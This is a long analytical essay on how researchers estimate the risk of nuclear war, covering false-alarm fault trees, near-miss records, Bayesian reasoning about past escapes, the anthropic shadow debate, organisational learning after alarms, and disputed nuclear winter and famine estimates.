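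The authors had almost no evidence about the last step, a leader's decision to launch. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for any known cases. They knew of no false alarm that had reached a leader during a crisis, so the average chance of a launch stayed at 50%. For calmer times they counted one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. That case lowered their average estimate of the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false alarm in peacetime to one in three. The estimate is this high because there are so few cases, and it isn't evidence of how presidents behave.

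The 1995 rocket also shows that a near miss can be evidence of both danger and restraint. Podvig doubts that the alarm led Yeltsin to use his nuclear briefcase. If he is right and the case comes off the list, the average chance of a launch in peacetime rises from a third to a half, because the only known example of restraint would be gone. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues found that halving the number of false alarms did not halve the risk, since fewer past alarms also meant less evidence that officers stop alarms from going further.

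The table gives the yearly chance that either country launches because of a mistaken warning, based on 10,000 runs of the calculation with each input drawn at random from its range.

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

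In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. As a check, the authors compared their results with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when no such war occurred. A record of that length is enough to reject an average estimate above 8% a year, so it is consistent with their average of 2%. They admit the test is weak, since many readers would already find 8% absurd.

A more serious problem is that Barrett and colleagues treat Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory, the Soviet half of the tree hardly applies to the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues found that keeping one country's forces off high alert half the time would cut the risk by about a quarter, so removing one country's mistaken launches should roughly halve it. This correction is small compared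 with the range of their estimates, which spans a factor of 350.

The fault tree is more useful for comparing policies, because an error that affects every option equally does not change their ranking. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, since leaders would have more time to discover that an alarm was false.

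The authors note that their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but his figure covers nuclear war from every cause, while theirs covers only mistaken launches. They also borrowed his estimate of how often crises occur, so the two figures are not fully independent.

### Sixty incidents and no probability

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war between states. They sort the routes into 14 scenarios on two main branches. On the first, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. This branch has six scenarios, because the threat can be a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent. On the second branch, a government wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. Its eight scenarios include technical faults, military exercises that look real,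 and a terrorist bomb that leaders blame on another state. The total rate is the sum of the two branches:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(first strike, given a threat) + λ(false belief) × P(launch, given a false belief)

The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. It includes a formula but gives no probability, on the grounds that an estimate would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong.

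Baum and colleagues found it difficult to judge how close each incident came to war. In their account, a state uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so exceeds a threshold. Outsiders can't observe the inclination or the threshold, which both depend on the people in charge and the state of relations. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came, as the dispute between Lewis and Tertrais shows. Baum and colleagues write that the 1995 rocket "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons", but Podvig's research contradicts this.

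The same list of 60 incidents gives very different estimates depending on these judgments. If the incidents carried an average 1% chance of war, one would expect 0.6 wars in 72 years, or about a 0.8% chance of war per year. An average of 0.1% gives about 0.08% per year, and an average of 5% gives about 4%.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, has proposed a shortcut that avoids judging each near miss separately. Other industries record both near misses and accidents, so their ratio can be applied to nuclear war. Suppose an industry has one accident for every 100 near misses. At that ratio, 60 nuclear near misses in 72 years would imply about a 0.8% chance of nuclear war per year. This method gives a quick check on intuition that doesn't depend on how dramatic any one story sounds.

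There are good reasons to doubt that the ratio of accidents to near misses in other fields applies to nuclear war. One is that the fields may define near misses differently. An airline may record any departure from safe practice, however many safeguards remain, whereas a list of nuclear incidents may include only those that alarmed somebody enough to write about them. Bennett adds that airline safety and anaesthesia have enough accidents and near misses to study, and that deliberate harm in both fields is either rare or mostly preventable at an acceptable cost. A government could start a nuclear war deliberately, and an accident ratio doesn't measure how often that happens. Nor can anyone check the ratio against history, because there has never been an accidental nuclear war.

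Hellman also borrows from other fields, but he does so separately for each step in the chain of events. To estimate whether a fuel leak on Concorde would cause a fire, he would start with data from other aircraft and then adjust for differences in airflow and sources of ignition. An analyst who uses a single ratio for the whole chain can't make such adjustments.

### Ten escapes at 25% each

Julia Galef, an interviewer and writer, put to Toby Ord a problem with giving near misses high odds of ending in war. If there have been ten near misses, and each carried a 25% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so either the world has been very lucky or 25% is too high.

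If each near miss carried a 1% chance of war, the chance of ten escapes would be about 90%, or 16 times as high as if each carried a 25% chance. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should end up about 94% confident in the lower one. But ten escapes cannot show how low the true figure is, because at 0.1% each, the chance of escaping all ten is 99%, which is hardly different from 90%.

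A fuller treatment starts with a prior, meaning a spread of belief over the possible values of the chance that a near miss leads to war, before looking at the record. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the values that make the record more likely. The table shows the results for three priors, assuming that every near miss has the same unknown chance of leading to war and that, given this chance, the outcomes are independent.

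| Prior for the chance of war per near miss | Average before | Average after ten escapes | Chance of war in the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50% | 8.3% | 48% |
| Equal weight on each tenfold range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 | 11% | 1.4% | 11% |
| Strong initial confidence that the chance is near 1% or lower | 1% | 0.9% | 8% |

The first prior, which Barrett and colleagues used for leaders' decisions, gives a one-in-two chance that the true figure is above 50%. Few people who study nuclear weapons would accept that, even though the prior looks neutral. The second treats a figure between 0.1% and 1% as just as plausible as one between 10% and 100%, and leads to an estimate about six times lower from the same history. The third is as firm as if one had already seen 98 harmless near misses, so ten more barely change the estimate.

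The results also depend on treating the ten near misses as separate trials. Several of the best-known incidents happened within days of each other in October 1962, under the same two leaders. If all ten escapes had a single cause, such as leaders who would never have launched regardless of what their officers told them, the record amounts to one trial. The chance of escaping is then 75% instead of 5.6%, so the escapes are not surprising. Under the first prior, a single escape lowers the average only to 33%.

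This dependence does not necessarily make the future look worse. If the common cause was leaders' caution, and that caution lasts, later near misses are safer than the 25% figure suggests. But past escapes give little reason to expect more if they depended on a trait of a few people who have since left office. Also, if one of the near misses had ended badly enough, there might have been nobody left to count the escapes. The next section discusses this problem.

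### Fame, secrecy and the missing cases

All these calculations take a list of near misses as given, but the list is a biased sample. Some incidents are famous because they make good stories. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests that the B-59 submarine incident carried roughly a 25% chance that the crew would use the nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. His estimate assumes the reports are correct, but Radchenko has shown that the testimony is contradictory, and Baum and colleagues mention accounts in which the submarine was never close to firing. Estimates for this one incident can therefore range from about 25% to almost zero, depending on which account is used.

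Other incidents remain secret. Bennett points out that governments have strong reasons to conceal close calls and how their warning systems work, though people involved occasionally exaggerate close calls. Some operators may never have learned that they nearly caused an accident. Governments also release information late. The public learned only in 1992 that Soviet forces had taken battlefield nuclear weapons to Cuba, and only in 2002 that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes.

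The evidence is also uneven between countries. The false-alarm counts in the fault tree all come from the United States, and Barrett and colleagues applied them to Russia as well. The American data end in the mid-1980s, when NORAD chose to stop publishing them. If a list of near misses contains many American computer faults and few Chinese or Pakistani ones, the difference may reflect which records are available more than how much danger there was in each country.

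Bennett argues that a more complete list of known close calls would help to set a lower bound on the risk. It would do so for the number of incidents but not necessarily for the chance of war, because each hidden incident also ended without war. Under the first prior in the table, ten near misses without a war imply an expected 0.83 wars in the next ten. If there were actually 40 near misses over the same period, all without a war, the average chance per incident falls to 2.4%, and the expected number of wars in the next 40 is 0.95. Quadrupling the number of incidents therefore raises the expected number of wars by only about 14%. The result would change more if the hidden incidents were unusually serious or revealed a weakness that nobody had noticed.

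The length of the peace matters far more. If we treat each of the 66 years that Hellman counts since 1955 as a trial, the same flat prior gives a 1 in 68 chance of nuclear war next year, or about 1.5%, without using any near misses. Hellman's figure of about 1% is close to that. Near misses matter mainly to his argument that the true figure is not much lower, and that part of his argument depends most on disputed history.

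### Whether the risk of an accident has fallen

Most of the famous incidents happened before 1991. Many people believe the end of the Cold War greatly reduced the danger, and there are reasons to agree. Leaders who do not expect an attack are less likely to believe a false alarm. Governments have also fixed some of the faults that near misses exposed, as the Soviet Union apparently did when it added a satellite with a second view of the American missile fields. Barrett and colleagues concede that their estimate of how often crises occur is probably too high for the period after the Cold War, because it draws mainly on that conflict.

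They reply that both countries still keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, and that surprising errors have continued. In 2007 an American aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles by mistake, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. Neither event was a near miss for nuclear war, but both are evidence that those in charge had not eliminated serious mistakes. The lack of reported false alarms is weak evidence of safety because the military no longer publishes the numbers.

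Hellman considers whether governments learned from the 1962 crisis and finds evidence on both sides. No later dispute over Cuba became a full crisis, which suggests that they did, but the fact that such disputes still arose suggests that they did not learn enough. He makes the convenient assumption that the two cancel out, but does not show that they do.

Better equipment and better relations affect different terms in the formula. New sensors may reduce false alarms, while a crisis makes leaders more likely to believe those that remain. If the fault tree assumes that leaders ignore alarms in calm times, the risk is roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis. Relations between Russia and the West deteriorated badly after Barrett and colleagues published in 2013, so a reduction based on the friendlier 1990s no longer applies. Equipment may well be safer than it was in 1983, but that doesn't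 mean the total risk is lower.

### Current estimates and what they measure

Published estimates often appear to disagree because they describe different events over different periods. In a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, national security experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. According to Barrett and colleagues, the most common answer was about 5%, and 79% of respondents expected terrorists to be responsible. A terrorist attack might destroy one city, but it would not be a nuclear war between states. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that the survey's design raised the estimates.

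In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year for the period between the Cold War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. William Perry, a former American defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, told him in 2021 that he agreed. Hellman compares this to playing Russian roulette with the world once every 15 years. He thought that while the war in Ukraine continued, the risk was equivalent to pulling the trigger about once a year, or a one-in-six annual chance of major nuclear war. He offered no calculation for the higher figure. The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence against it, because a one-in-six annual risk still leaves a 58% chance of avoiding one for three years.

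Perry believed that someone was more likely to use a nuclear weapon in the Ukraine war than during the Cuban missile crisis. Using one weapon on a battlefield would break a taboo that has held since 1945, but it would be far smaller than the exchange between Russia and the United States that most people imagine when they worry about nuclear winter.

Ord estimated a roughly 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. The table compares this with the other estimates on a common scale, assuming that each rate stays constant for a century.

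| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 method | Full-scale war that begins with a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | American or Russian launch on a mistaken warning | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 59% (2% to over 99%) |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | 1% (0.3% to 3%) | 63% (26% to 95%) |
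| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.05% | 5% |

Hellman and Ord are describing much the same event, yet their yearly figures differ by a factor of about 20. We cannot tell from the historical record which is right. The chance of getting through the 66 years after 1955 without such a war would have been 52% at Hellman's rate and 97% at Ord's, so the absence of one favours Ord's figure by less than two to one.

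## What it shows that no nuclear war followed

Some researchers argue that survival is a poor guide to past danger. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back, so any observer will find that humanity has survived, whether the danger was large or small. If they are right, decades without nuclear war do not support Ord's lower estimate even slightly.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make this argument about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate how often these disasters happen from the traces they leave, such as craters and layers of ash. But people can study those traces only on a planet where people exist. A disaster that ended life on Earth, or prevented humans from evolving, could not appear in our past, however often such disasters strike planets like ours. The histories that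 observers can see are therefore a biased sample of those that could have happened, because they leave out the most destructive events. Ćirković and colleagues call this gap the anthropic shadow, and infer that estimates drawn from the record will be too low.

Their main example gives a supereruption an even chance of happening in a million years, and gives humans a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Picture 1,000 planets that face these odds. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and the inhabitants of 50 survive. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets. On only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would historians find an eruption in their past. With P for the chance of the disaster and Q for the chance of surviving it, the general formula is

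P(disaster in the past, given that we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of one in two is 5.5 times the one in eleven that survivors would see. This ratio grows without limit as Q, the chance that humanity survives the event, approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

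Ćirković and colleagues use this result against a well-known argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, which collide at higher energies than accelerators can reach. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed the opposite. They accept that evidence independent of the Earth's survival can avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars.

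They list nuclear war as a possible existential risk but do not try to correct its record, and they note that deep history generally provides little information about dangers that humans create. Extending their argument to the Cold War requires treating decades without nuclear war like a geological record with no fatal eruption.

### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could look back on humanity's extinction but denies that this biases estimates of risk. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have. They shouldn't discount it merely because they could not easily have had different evidence. Humanity has survived, which is more likely if fatal disasters are rare.

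Thomas argues that the ratio of 5.5 captures one effect but omits another that cancels it. Suppose a planet's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which the inhabitants had a one in ten chance of surviving. The chance of an eruption in each period might be one in two, or it might be one in eleven, as the record suggests. The inhabitants are about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is one in eleven. Among planets whose inhabitants survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, because inhabitants of a dangerous planet usually survive only if it has had unusually few eruptions. Dividing 280 by four gives odds of roughly 70 to one in favour of one in eleven, so the record was a good guide to the chance of an eruption.

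Ćirković and colleagues account for the factor of four but not the factor of 280. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

To show that it makes no difference whose survival was at stake, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, whose planet faces no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns that it has had no fatal eruptions. Her existence never depended on the Earth avoiding them, so she can count its long survival as evidence that they are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. He knows only one thing that she doesn't, "I am Jack", and it has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should draw the same conclusion as Jill about how rare fatal eruptions are.

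Selection can still mislead in other cases. Thomas describes an angler, Sarah, whose net has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but this is almost no evidence about smaller fish, because the size of the holes had nothing to do with the pond. If she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the same catch would be strong evidence that the pond had no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so she cannot draw a conclusion from that fact alone.

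In another example, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned little about the diet, since he could probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, he would have good evidence that the diet was healthy. A selection effect therefore remains when somebody chooses cases by their outcome and would have found suitable ones whatever the risk. It would apply to nuclear war if someone had searched thousands of planets for a peaceful one and then shown us its history.

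A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that our own existence selected what we observe. Whether this reply works depends on a disputed question about how to reason when chance determines the number of observers. If you did not know which person you were, learning your identity should shift your belief towards worlds with fewer people, because you are ten times as likely to be any given person in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100. So if people should match their beliefs to the known odds before they learn who they are, then afterwards they should think outcomes with fewer people, such as an early extinction, more likely than those odds imply. Thomas thinks people should instead match their beliefs to the odds in ordinary situations, when they already know who they are. He acknowledges that this choice is controversial, but the alternative has a serious drawback, since even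 predicting a coin toss could require a theory of how many people would exist after heads and after tails.

### Two possible worlds

A simple example shows how much the dispute matters for nuclear war. Suppose we begin by thinking two worlds equally likely. In the dangerous world, the chance of a nuclear war over the whole period was 50%, and in the safer world it was 5%. No war happened. The chance of peace was 50% in the dangerous world and 95% in the safer one, so by Bayes' rule

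P(safer world, given peace) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 66%

Someone who gives survival no weight as evidence treats peace as certain in both worlds, because nobody would be around to observe anything else. Peace is then not evidence for either world, so their confidence in the safer one stays at 50%. Someone who does update on peace puts the chance of war over another period of the same length at about 21%, compared with 27.5% for someone who does not.

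The two figures differ modestly, and both are worrying. If Thomas is right, the absence of nuclear war is evidence that the risk was low, but here it is weak evidence, because the dangerous world also had an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. His result that the observed rate will be close to the true rate holds only for a long record, and one planet's history since 1945 is short.

### A war that left survivors

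The example assumes that a nuclear war would leave nobody to look back on it. That may be true of a war that caused extinction, but most nuclear wars that people have imagined would leave survivors. After a war that destroyed several cities, billions of people would know that it had happened. We could have found such a war in our history but don't, and even a firm believer in the anthropic shadow can count its absence as evidence.

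The table repeats the calculation with different values of Q, here the chance that people would be able to look back after a war. It follows the rule a believer in the shadow would use, which is to assume that observers exist and calculate how likely they would be to find a peaceful past in each world.

| Chance that people could look back after a war | Confidence in the safer world |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
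| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 66% |

In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, the true chance of a nuclear war is at most 1/Q times the chance that survivors would see, where Q is the probability that a war leaves people able to look back on it. If Q is 90%, the record understates the risk by a factor of at most 1.11, so the result is almost the same as with ordinary updating. Ord's estimates imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. Even if each of those left no observers, the correction would be only about 2%, which is tiny compared with the factor of about 20 between Hellman's and Ord's estimates.

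Q could be lower than the chance that somebody survives, because people living at subsistence level after a collapse might not keep records or study the causes of the war. If only half of nuclear wars left a society able to do so, the correction could reach a factor of two, which is still small compared with the disagreement over the estimates.

In Parfit's war, which kills 99% of people, each person's own chance of survival is only 1%. Treating that as the relevant chance would rule out a great deal of ordinary learning. A motorist who has driven the same mountain road for twenty years has good evidence that it is not very dangerous, even though she could never have looked back on her own fatal crash there.

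### How people respond to a narrow escape

Believers in the anthropic shadow worry that we can learn less from our survival than it seems. Research on near misses supports a related worry, that people take too much comfort from having escaped. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real prospect of ending in disaster but by chance did not. This is narrower than the usual meaning for nuclear incidents, because it counts only disasters prevented by luck. A house that escaped a wildfire only because the wind changed late is no safer in the next fire.

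Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes the two parts of the research. In one, participants who had experienced a near miss with flood damage chose less flood insurance than those who had not experienced one, and some chose none, although the researchers had given them information that pointed to a high risk. In the other, participants who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane. The experts behaved in the same way as the public.

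How people interpret the escape also matters. *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, remembered as disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" ones, remembered as disasters that almost happened. People told how an event had almost caused harm were more likely to take precautions than people who saw only a lucky outcome. This comparison shows that a reminder of the danger can counteract false comfort, but not that a near miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one. Dillon thinks the effect comes mainly from how dangerous the event feels, not from a new estimate of how likely it is.

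Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996, when residents left before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The needless evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire than before it, yet planned more precautions. A narrow escape can apparently both reassure people and prompt them to prepare.

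These studies cannot show whether generals and presidents have become too relaxed. Participants in the insurance experiment had information about the risk, and their escape gave them no reason to revise their estimate of it. Nobody has comparable information about nuclear war, so it may be reasonable to become somewhat less afraid after an escape. Someone who thought each near miss had a 25% chance of ending in war should lower that estimate after ten escapes.

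How much to lower the estimated risk of nuclear war after a near miss depends partly on whether a planned safeguard or luck stopped the danger. A commander who treats both cases the same because neither caused harm is making the mistake that Dillon and her colleagues describe.

### What nuclear organisations changed after alarms

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, propose that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. In their experiments, people rated managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure as highly as those whose projects had succeeded without a near miss. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for being lucky. Tinsley has since written that many man-made disasters follow near misses that gave organisations a chance to prevent them. She blames the failure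 to learn from these near misses partly on poor leadership and partly on basic features of human psychology.

Nuclear forces did make changes after at least some of their false alarms. After an exercise tape caused the American alarm of November 1979, new procedures ensured that training tapes could not run on the main warning system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Like the extra satellite that the Soviet Union apparently added after 1983, this change addressed the fault that had caused the alarm, as one would expect of an organisation that learns.

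But removing one fault did not prevent others. Kimball writes that three more malfunctions set off the American warning systems within months of the 1979 alarm. A faulty computer chip apparently caused one of the 1980 alarms, which no rule about tapes could have prevented. After the 1979 alarm, a senior State Department adviser said that false alerts of this kind were not rare.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to *BOOK REVIEWS The Limits of Safety*, he begins with two opposing theories of accidents and organisational learning. High-reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they build in backups, train their staff well and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that small failures in complex systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw,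 so serious accidents will eventually happen even in well-run organisations. It is also more pessimistic about learning, since people who fear blame have reason to hide or play down mistakes. Petrov's belief that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat fits this pattern.

Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the American military had a worse safety record than people knew, but a better one than they should reasonably have expected. Sagan attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. If he is right, replacing careless officers or banning one kind of tape would help, but some risk of a serious accident would remain as long as the weapons existed.

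The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit both theories. Officers recognised every alarm as false and engineers dealt with the causes they found, as high reliability theory would predict, but new faults kept appearing in other parts of the system, as normal accident theory would predict. To choose between the theories, one would need to know whether dangerous alarms became rarer after the repairs, and by how much. The public record can't settle this, because a quiet decade could mean that the repairs worked, that the military kept its failures secret, or that by chance nothing went wrong.

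Even the number of accidents is uncertain. In his *Introduction* to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on near misses, Drollette (2023) reports that the United States officially recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", a term for the worst accidents with nuclear weapons, such as unintended launches and losses. In the same issue, the journalist Eric Schlosser argues that the true number is probably in the hundreds. Most such accidents were at most near misses for a nuclear explosion, and they are little evidence of how leaders would respond to a warning of attack.

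Drollette's example of successful learning is the ozone hole. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says in an interview for the issue that the hole could have covered the whole planet by 2050 if governments had not eliminated the chemicals responsible, chlorofluorocarbons, under the Montreal Protocol. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer before it became a global catastrophe, and could keep measuring to see whether the ban was working. Outsiders can't check the American warning system this way because NORAD no longer publishes its counts of false alarms.

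## How bad nuclear winter and climate change could be

People who agreed on the chance of a nuclear war could still disagree by billions about how many people it would kill. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Stanford University's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, describes existing estimates as ranging from no deaths to the death of everyone on Earth. According to the announcement, explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, and environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, mostly through hunger.

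### From burning cities to famine

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can set fire to buildings kilometres away, and the shock wave wrecks other buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air that carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or washes out in the rain, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world, causing the cooling and crop failure of a nuclear winter.

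Soot can also rise on its own, because the dark particles absorb sunlight and heat the air around them. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* concluded that strong subtropical sunlight would lift smoke high into the stratosphere after a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, which make up less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* estimated that a war of the same size between India and Pakistan would produce about five million tonnes of soot, and calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its initial amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in previous studies. After a decade, about a third would remain at the newer rate, compared with 8% to 21% at the older rates.

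The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite in their review of extinction risks, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Xia's team fed six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used crop and fishery models to calculate how much food each country would have. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

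| Weapons used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

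With the least soot, farmland would cool by up to 1.5°C, and crops would yield about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. With the most soot, farmland would cool by up to 14.8°C, and calorie yields would fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years. The last row implies that about 80% of the world's people would starve, based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion used in the calculation.

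These figures depend heavily on what people would do. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half the grain they normally feed to animals. They left out changes that could save lives, such as planting hardier crops or growing food that needs little light. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

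The trade assumption alone makes a large difference. According to the same calculations, if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's population, leaving about 350 million people without food. The figure in the table's first row is lower, at 255 million, because it assumes people would eat some of the animal feed. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people could starve, but Xia's team found that there would in principle be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops grown for animals. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, because roughly three quarters of the world's food calories would be gone.

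### Whether the soot would reach the stratosphere

The main scientific dispute is about an earlier step. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) modelled the same kind of war between India and Pakistan. The study, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American centre of nuclear weapons research, simulated the fires as well as the climate. It found only small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

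The two sides roughly agree on how much soot there would be. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports that the Los Alamos team expected about four million tons of carbon to enter the air, against up to five million in the work it challenged. But the Los Alamos team did not expect the carbon to stay in the air. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two groups and traces their opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion. A firestorm over a dense city could carry soot much higher than a wind-driven fire moving through a suburb.

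Another team tested this in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* by modelling individual fire plumes and putting the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, simulated fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. This suggests that the cooling depends on which places burn, so each side's findings could hold for a different kind of war. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher, and his colleagues published a reply to Reisner's team, who answered it, but this did not settle the dispute.

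Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, and it stayed for many months. Xia's team takes this as support for its models. The fires do show that sunlight can lift soot further once it is high enough, but they put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. They also burned forests, so they cannot show how much soot a burning city would send that high.

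At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies reviewed the science independently and published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee, which did no modelling of its own, found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how people would respond. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. A blast can put out flames or leave smouldering rubble from which fire later spreads, and nobody knows how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain. The committee concluded that reasonable assumptions about the soot could lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario".

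Most of the disagreement about whether there would be a nuclear winter is therefore about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. New climate simulations do not resolve it if they start with the soot already there. For example, Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes a University of Exeter study of a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The study found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in parts of Russia, and that the disruption would last around six years. But the researchers assumed that five million tonnes of soot had already reached the stratosphere, which Reisner's team disputes.

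The National Academies also question the size of the wars in older studies. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest, because they expect a country to keep about half its stockpile in reserve. They also expect military planners to aim more at targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. Both points make the figure of 5.3 billion look more like a worst case than a forecast for a war between Russia and the United States. But Reisner's team modelled a regional war with about 100 small weapons, so their result does not show that such a war would be safe for the climate.

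### From one launch to extinction

A near miss for a nuclear launch is a more distant miss for everything that might follow. The chance that it would have ended in extinction is

P(extinction) = P(launch) × P(full exchange, given a launch) × P(nuclear winter, given a full exchange) × P(extinction, given nuclear winter)

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation. In this example, an alarm had a one-in-ten chance of causing a launch, which is far higher than Podvig's account of 1983 supports.

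| Step | Chance, if the previous step happens | Chance at the time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A country launches nuclear weapons | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The launch leads to a full exchange | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 |
| The exchange causes a nuclear winter | 1 in 2 | 1 in 80 |
| The nuclear winter causes extinction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,000 |

On these numbers, the alarm was 800 times more likely to lead to a launch than to extinction. If the chance of a launch was one in 1,000, the chance of extinction falls to one in 800,000. The alarm is no evidence about the third row, which depends on fires and soot. If nuclear winter followed only one full exchange in 20, the chance of extinction would be ten times lower.

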